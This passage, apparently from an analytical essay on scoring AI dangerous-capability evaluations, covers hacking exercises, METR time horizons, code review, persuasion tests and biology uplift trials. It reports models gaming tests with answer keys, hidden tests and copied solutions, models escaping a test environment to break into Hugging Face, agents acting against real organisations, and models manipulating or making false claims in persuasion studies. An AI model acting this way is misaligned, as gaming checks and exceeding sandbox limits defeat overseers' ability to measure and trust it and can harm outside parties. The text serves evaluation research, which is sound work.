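So far I have followed the reviewers in treating shortcuts as false credit, which is right if the target capability is the skill the exercise was built around. CAISI's *Background* argues that a solution undermines the measurement if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a rule or knew it was doing something wrong. A posted solution to an old competition won't help anyone break into a hospital's network. Giving credit for using one also favours models that ignore the spirit of the instructions over those that respect it.

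But a real attacker doesn't have to follow instructions, so some of these "cheats" count as successes if the test is meant to measure the ability to break in by any means.

In some CVE-Bench tasks, the agent has to knock a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw, but several models used cruder means instead. This showed that they could take down that server, which is what its owner would care about, but not that they could exploit the flaw. I would still hesitate to call taking down a server this way a dangerous capability, because attackers have had crude ways of overloading servers for decades and a model that uses one adds little to what they can already do.

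A solution is harder to score when the agent uses a real flaw other than the intended one. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working attacks, gives credit only if the agent captures the flag and a judge model finds that it used the intended flaw. This is a reasonable way to compare how well models exploit flaws of a given difficulty, but it is too strict as an estimate of danger, because real attackers would use an easier flaw if they found one.

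Some agents leave the exercise altogether. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment while working on ExploitGym and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for solutions. OpenAI described the incident as "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and Axios (2026) headlined its article *AI's alarming new skill*. It would be wrong to count such a run as evidence that a model can't hack.

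OpenAI's in-house version of the test checked only the flag, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face. Answer-only scoring would have given them a point for an exercise they hadn't solved, while the published rule would have given them zero. The break-in made no difference to the score under either rule, though it was much better evidence of dangerous ability than anything in the exercise.

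Some steps outside the limits are less impressive. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated network attack. AISI left internet access open to give the agents what a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, and the most serious attempts failed. A failed attempt is better evidence of a model's willingness to act than of its ability, which these tests are meant to measure. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

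How much a solution shows about real-world hacking ability depends partly on whether the model's route would exist outside the test. An answer key would not, but a published attack on widely used software often works on real systems because many organisations are slow to install updates. An exposed flag is an intermediate case, since people do leave passwords exposed on real systems but finding one takes little skill. Weaknesses in the software that isolates a test can also exist in other companies' systems, so an agent that finds and exploits one has probably shown an ability it could use outside the test.

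CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up further details of the flaw. It now lets them download and inspect the affected software, because human researchers would do the same. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that rules which block legitimate strategies may hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. The new rules still forbid looking up published attacks, so they test whether a model can develop an attack itself, an ability that an attacker doesn't need if they can download one.

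CAISI also suggests automatically marking rule violations as failures when they are common. This seems fair for ranking models but can be badly wrong for judging danger, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. I would rather see evaluators set such runs aside, close the shortcut, let the model try again, and report any real break-in separately from the score. If closing the shortcut means cutting off the internet, agents also lose the ability to install tools and read documentation online. CAISI's compromise for hacking tests is to allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

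When a model does something other than attempt the exercise, we don't know whether it would have succeeded if it had tried. If nobody repeats the run, it shouldn't count towards ruling out a capability.

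## Reviews of autonomous software work

Evaluators test whether a model can write software for a day without help partly because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development until people could no longer check it properly. A model that can finish long projects alone could also pursue projects that its developers don't want. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) therefore treats autonomy and the automation of AI research as capabilities that could lead to a loss of control over AI systems. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include one for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also adapted SWE-bench, a public set of software tasks, for use under the framework.

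### What a time horizon measures

METR summarises this ability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

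According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from paid professionals with about five years' experience who are new to the project. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. A model tries each task several times, each run counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

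Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, h is the horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This method mostly scores only the final answer, but it also grades some of the process. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have exploited a flaw in the test, and people review the flagged runs and correct the scores.

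The one-half success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would therefore help it less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

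### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

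| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50 per cent at about 8.5 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the model cheated in another quarter of its runs on the 16-hour tasks and the evaluators counted those runs as passes, its success rate on those tasks would rise to 65 per cent and its horizon to about 150 hours. With a success rate of 70 per cent on those tasks, the horizon would be about 1,250 hours.

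No task in the example takes 150 hours, so that horizon depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR had the same difficulty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) take people eight hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Missed credit on easy tasks can also make a strong model's main figure, its 50 per cent horizon, too high. In a review of its own method, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without those failures. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

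None of the three rules measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have done those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs is also valid only if the remaining ones are a fair sample, which is doubtful if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

The lowest estimate probably understates the model's skill, unless METR missed a good deal of cheating. In the repeated hacking exercises, several models that had often cheated solved many more challenges honestly once the instructions forbade cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 four months earlier. Neither comparison shows how much too low the estimate is.

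METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

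The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A consistent error in those times, however, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump, and the other benchmark scores could also reflect cheating.

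### Asking maintainers to review the code

Even when a model doesn't cheat, passing automatic tests doesn't prove that its software is good enough to use. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual reviews on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 per cent of runs. After excluding runs where the agent had found the human solution online, METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged, or added to the project, without further work.

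Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. One of those got the core function wrong, which is false credit even if the target capability is only writing working code. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR roughly estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original job took. The reviewers found the core function wrong in all 11 solutions that had failed the tests. So this small sample contained false credit but no sign of missed credit.

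In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code contributions from five AI models without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and the main analysis used contributions that had passed its automatic tests. METR told the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, which had counted against every passing solution in the earlier study.

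Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written contributions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose code the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores (35 points without it), and roughly half of the contributions that had passed the tests would not have been accepted.

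Dividing by 0.68 applies the earlier correction for false and missed credit, with m = 0.32 and f = 0. This assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. If they accepted one bad contribution in ten, the adjusted score in the example would be 41 per cent instead of 50, and the gap would be larger. The 68 per cent is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 is consistent with a true rate of about 54 to 80 per cent. That range would put the adjusted score between 43 and 63 per cent. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

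On METR's second measure, which depends less on the adjustment, a contribution passed if the maintainers rated it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human contributions reached roughly that level, so there was less noise to correct for, but the models' scores still fell by about half. The maintainers' pickiness about finishing touches therefore can't explain the whole gap.

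The choice of scorer also changes the measured time horizon. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Correct code that fails the tests

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every contribution that failed the automatic tests, so it can detect contributions that the tests wrongly passed but not ones they wrongly failed. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed contributions to 27 tasks and found acceptable code on only one task. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, the result would be consistent with the tests wrongly rejecting code on up to about 19 per cent of tasks.

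OpenAI found much stronger evidence that the same benchmark marks working solutions wrong. It audited the 27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject working solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

The two results can both be right, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected code that a maintainer would accept. A working but untidy contribution might fail both the tests and the review. METR's assumption may therefore cause little error in estimates of how much code is ready to merge, but it could leave many working solutions uncounted if the target capability is writing code that works.

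The benchmark's intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, has the same problem. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder reports that top scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that some models had copied the solution from a project's history. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect real skill, but the score doesn't show how many.

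### Does dangerous code have to be tidy?

Whether rejected code could still be dangerous depends on why the maintainers rejected it. Someone breaking into a computer doesn't need readable code or good documentation. If a maintainer would reject a program only for its style, the automatic test is a better measure of its usefulness to an attacker than the maintainer's decision. But attack code that fails at its core function is useless, and code that breaks other software may alert the target's owner.

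The maintainers rejected contributions for all these kinds of reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more of the automatic tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing contributions had faults in their core function. Some of the increase in its score was therefore false credit, even by an attacker's standards. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which would matter less to an attacker. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so its acceptance rate probably understates how well it could write rough code that works.

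The maintainers' standards matter more for automating AI research, where later work often builds on earlier code. METR expects good documentation and testing to become more useful as projects grow, although AI systems might need less of both than people do.

The two studies show that test scores overstated how much finished work these agents delivered, but they don't rule out that the models could deliver it with better elicitation. The models had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work. A reminder to add documentation might have fixed some of the faults.

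### Tasks that are hard to score

In November 2026, METR published results for newer models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

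So there is still a gap between checkable work and work that needs expert judgement. The maintainers found a slightly different gap, because they judged the same code that the automatic tests had scored. Here the tasks differ, and designing a useful evaluation may be harder than fixing a software problem, whoever does the scoring. The newest model in the maintainers' study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study can't show how much of current models' code would pass review. It is also weak evidence about the trend. Automatic scores rose faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

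Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmark horizons overstate performance on everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent success, and its METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so scoring may account for only part of the difference.

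A model with poor judgement can still speed up AI research if people choose the questions and check the results. Newsroom America mentions a separate, heavily redacted METR study from the same month, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, a test of models working alone could understate their effect on research even while its automatic scoring overstates the quality of their work.

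## Measuring persuasion by its result or by its methods

A hacking exercise has a flag, and a coding task has tests that the program must pass. Persuasion has neither, so evaluators have to choose something to stand in for the final answer, usually an effect on a listener or the opinion of a judge. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, compared nine published automated tests, in most of which a second AI model plays the listener. Six of them show the range:

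| Test | What the model has to do | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about politics or society | Change in the listener's rating of the claim |
| False Claim | Write a paragraph in favour of a wrong answer | How often the listener then gives that answer |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | Dollars the listener gives away, out of 100 |
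| MakeMeSay | Steer the listener into saying a secret codeword | How often the listener says it without noticing the trick |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | A rating from a model trained on human judgements |

In the last two, a model can score well without changing anyone's mind. Benign Request records whether the listener agreed to the request but leaves that out of the score.

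In process grading, evaluators look at how the model got its result. Suppose a model argues for closing a town's high street to cars and a resident moves ten points towards agreeing. The model might have cited a real traffic study, invented one, or told her that her neighbours would despise her if she disagreed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, would call citing the real study rational persuasion, because it gives her evidence she can weigh. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, with deception as a special case. Evaluators can grade the process by checking whether the model's claims are true, or by counting manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented deadlines.

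### Do the tests agree?

If the automated tests measured one ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran all nine tests on fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They used the same listener (GPT-4.1 mini) and the same judge (GPT-4o) whenever a test needed one. One test gave unstable results, so most of their analysis covers the other eight.

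The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25. Random noise in the scores explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raises the average only to 0.29. The average was 0.35 for the ten smaller or older models, mostly because the smallest ranked near the bottom, and 0.00 for the five most advanced. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but capability thresholds concern these models, and the choice of test may largely determine which of them looks most persuasive.

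Five of the eight tests set a task that a model can do by rational persuasion, and their results agreed moderately well (0.56). The other three, False Claim, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, require manipulation. Their results showed almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with those of the rational tests (0.06). This split is only suggestive, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number tried.

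The rational tests agree partly because models that are more capable in general tend to rank higher on them. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model two general benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The ranking from Subjective Opinion correlated more strongly with the combined result (0.90) than with any other persuasion test. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general capability predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and a test in which the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, while the correlation between False Claim and the meat test rose from −0.11 to 0.39.

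The correction shows whether a persuasion test adds anything to a general benchmark. But it would be a mistake to use it to judge danger, because a swindler's victim loses the same amount of money whether the model is especially good at persuasion or just generally clever.

### Refusals that look like weakness

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero in their main analysis because a model that refuses persuades nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay. It ranked in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests but in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Each refusal by a model that could have done the task adds to the missed-credit rate in the bias formula. Leaving out refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

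That count includes only open refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused False Claim outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it argued for the claim, the listener gave the wrong answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

If the corrections never misled the listener, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score would be about 33 per cent (0.36 × 0.91). A less persuasive model, one that persuaded at the median rate but declined only 12 per cent of the time, the lowest share in the study, would score about 55 per cent. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that a model declined to argue largely determined its place in the ranking (a correlation of −0.81). Counting only the paragraphs that argued as asked changed the order and raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26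 to 0.38.

The 91 per cent may overstate ability, because a model might decline the most absurd claims and argue only for the plausible ones, leaving an easy sample. METR had the same problem when it discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Developers can avoid this by testing a version of the model from before its final safety training, but outsiders usually have only the released version.

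Scoring a refusal as zero is fair if the test is meant to measure how the public product responds to a con artist who asks for help in those words. But the zero is poor evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a con artist can rephrase the request.

### Opinion change and the accuracy of the claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) reports one of the largest persuasion studies with human participants, run by AISI and several universities. UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The samples from the three experiments add up to 76,977, though anyone who joined more than one experiment would be counted each time.

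Across its versions, the AI persuader moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive chat. The most effective of eight strategies was supplying facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points. Telling the AI only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

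The researchers also graded part of the process. One model extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the chats, and another looked each one up on the web. The second model's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.84. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

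The set-ups that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved people's opinions by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average set-up made 5.6, with 16 per cent inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, a difference that the opinion score doesn't measure.

The 15.9 points include no false credit if the test is meant to measure the ability to change minds by any means. If it is meant to measure honest persuasion, they include false credit only to the extent that false claims did the persuading, and the evidence suggests that they mostly didn't. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. Telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, although this is a weak test because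 the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. One kind of extra training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation. The study compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers held the models to a debater's typing speed and message length, the models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims predicted opinion change very well, and better than the number of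 accurate claims did.

Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation (0.05) to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a model persuaded honestly just by asking the people it talked to.

### Manipulative cues

A persuader can also manipulate without saying anything false. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment fund. In one version of the instructions, they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another, not to deceive or invent facts. A control group read a set of slanted cards instead of chatting with the model.

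In the policy chats, a model judge found manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of responses under the first instructions and 8.8 per cent under the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or gave up part of a bonus for a cause. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures, but the researchers didn't count cues in those chats because they had checked the judge only on policy.

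People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the cause may run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Counting cues is therefore a poor substitute for measuring opinions, at least for this model. Opinion change is an equally poor measure of manipulation, because a model can manipulate people a great deal and change their opinions no more than it would have by arguing fairly. Akbulut and colleagues argue that attempts at manipulation wrong the person even when they fail, which is a reason to report them separately from opinion change.

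### From the experiment to the outside world

The size of a persuasion effect depends on the comparison group. In the *Science* study, a chat with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, but by only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The smaller number is closer to the uplift for a campaign that can already write good leaflets. The Gemini study makes the same kind of comparison, since its control group read slanted cards.

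Another problem with automated tests is that the simulated listener's instructions can determine the size of the effect. In Benign Request, the listener accepted almost everything until it was instructed to resist. Rankings are more stable than effect sizes. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the listener in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Simulation can also distort process grades, as Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones.

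Human participants are more realistic, but researchers pay them to engage. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people earned about £12 an hour and chatted for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot without being paid, so the scores probably overstate how persuasive the same model would be when people are free to ignore its messages.

Measuring opinions straight after the chat also raises the score. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models' immediate score was almost seven times too high as an estimate of lasting change from one conversation. The remaining effect does suggest that participants hadn't just been telling the researchers what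 they wanted to hear.

For some harms, however, the effect doesn't need to last. In the final 2026 experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later, but the charity had already received the first donation. The immediate score is also the right one for a fraudulent payment or a same-day vote, although people may guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus.

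Other features of these experiments probably make the scores too low. Each experiment measures the effect of a single conversation on an issue, while a companion app or a swindler may talk to the same person every day. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that static benchmarks miss harms that develop over sustained interaction, and a persuasion experiment with one chat is only slightly better at detecting them. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, seven conversations would produce a lasting shift of about 13 points, as large as the immediate effect of one. The total might be much smaller, since people may tire of the argument or have little room left to change their views. Neither of the Hackenburg studies tested how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

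Personalisation matters less than many people have feared. In the *Science* study, giving the models information about the person, such as age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. An attacker who had read someone's private messages would know far more, so the study doesn't show how much close targeting could add.

Better elicitation made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test of an unmodified model can therefore understate what a determined user could get from it.

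### Persuasion in EU rules and Google's framework

The EU's AI Act considers both the method and the result. Article 5, as Akbulut and colleagues quote it, forbids AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities if these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". A shift in opinion doesn't prove that a model used such methods or that it caused such harm. Experiments can't test for significant harm directly because causing it would be unethical, so researchers use small stakes and invented products.

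The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues. They advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used and how it scored refusals, since a low score on one manipulation task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

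Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It sets a capability threshold for each, which Google calls a "critical capability level". It also sets a lower level for CBRN threats, meant to catch significant risks earlier, but not for manipulation. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the manipulation threshold as "exploratory".

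Google initially defined the threshold by results. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. That wording leaves open how large a change must be to count as substantial and how long it must last. An evaluator could reasonably call a 12.9-point shift substantial and a 1.9-point shift too small, although both came from the same conversations.

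## Trials of what people achieve with a model's help in biology

The persuasion experiments with human participants compared people who had talked to a model with people who hadn't. Researchers can measure uplift in biology in much the same way. They recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half access to a model, assign everyone the same task and count how many finish it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Both groups can normally use the internet, because somebody planning harm could use it too.

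Vaccaro and colleagues propose an uplift ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 20 of 100 beginners make an edible cheddar using only the internet and 30 of 100 do so using the internet and a model, the ratio is 1.5. They also recommend giving the model the same task by itself, to see whether the person adds anything.

A trial like this comes closer to measuring the target capability than a set of questions does. In a question set, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, but a beginner whose cheese turns out rubbery has to figure out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand.

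### Five tasks in a real laboratory

Hands-on trials used to be rare, and mostly small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

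The participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who measured the samples didn't know which group had made them. The result depended on whether the cells were alive, so a fluent write-up couldn't earn credit the way it might under a rubric.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells growing, assembling two plasmids from pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did this, compared with five people without them.

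| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on every task except cloning, and its cloning results kept it from leading on the main outcome. Fourteen people in that group produced the virus, compared with nine in the other group, but only four of the fourteen had also finished the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are so small that two more successes would have put the group with models ahead.

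None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent), but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

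### Scoring the same trial by its steps

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. The group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. In a statistical analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that the models helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but judging by the step scores, they probably helped a little. The step scores are more informative here because only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks. The main outcome treats the other 144 as identical, whether they never started or failed at the last measurement.

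Still, 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who reaches a late step is also counted at every earlier one, and the same people attempted all four tasks, so one small early lead can be counted many times. The result also depends on how the tasks are divided into steps, as it did with the hacking checkpoints. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17.

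People passed one step just by saying that they had started, and another by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, people with models made their first request sooner than people without them, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. On that step, at least, part of the lead of people with models looks like false credit.

Other steps may not be necessary to reach the goal. The planned milestone for virus production measured how many cells had taken up the new DNA. In the group with models, 13.0 per cent reached this milestone but 18.2 per cent completed the task, so some people must have succeeded without reaching it. Hong and colleagues used a lower threshold for this step in their 22-step analysis.

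Participants could also have failed the end point's original pass mark for a reason unrelated to their skill, because the researchers had supplied too little DNA to make the planned amount of virus. The researchers cut the mark to a fifth of the original before they learned who had been in which group.

### How much help could the trial have missed?

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A null result is therefore weak evidence against models giving moderate help.

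The trial is better evidence against very large help. The uplift ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to replace "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then check whether the data exclude it. One of their examples of a worrying effect is a ratio of five. The trial's interval excludes that, which is reassuring about these novices and these models, but it does not exclude a doubling, which could also be worrying.

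After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Similar models, but on a computer

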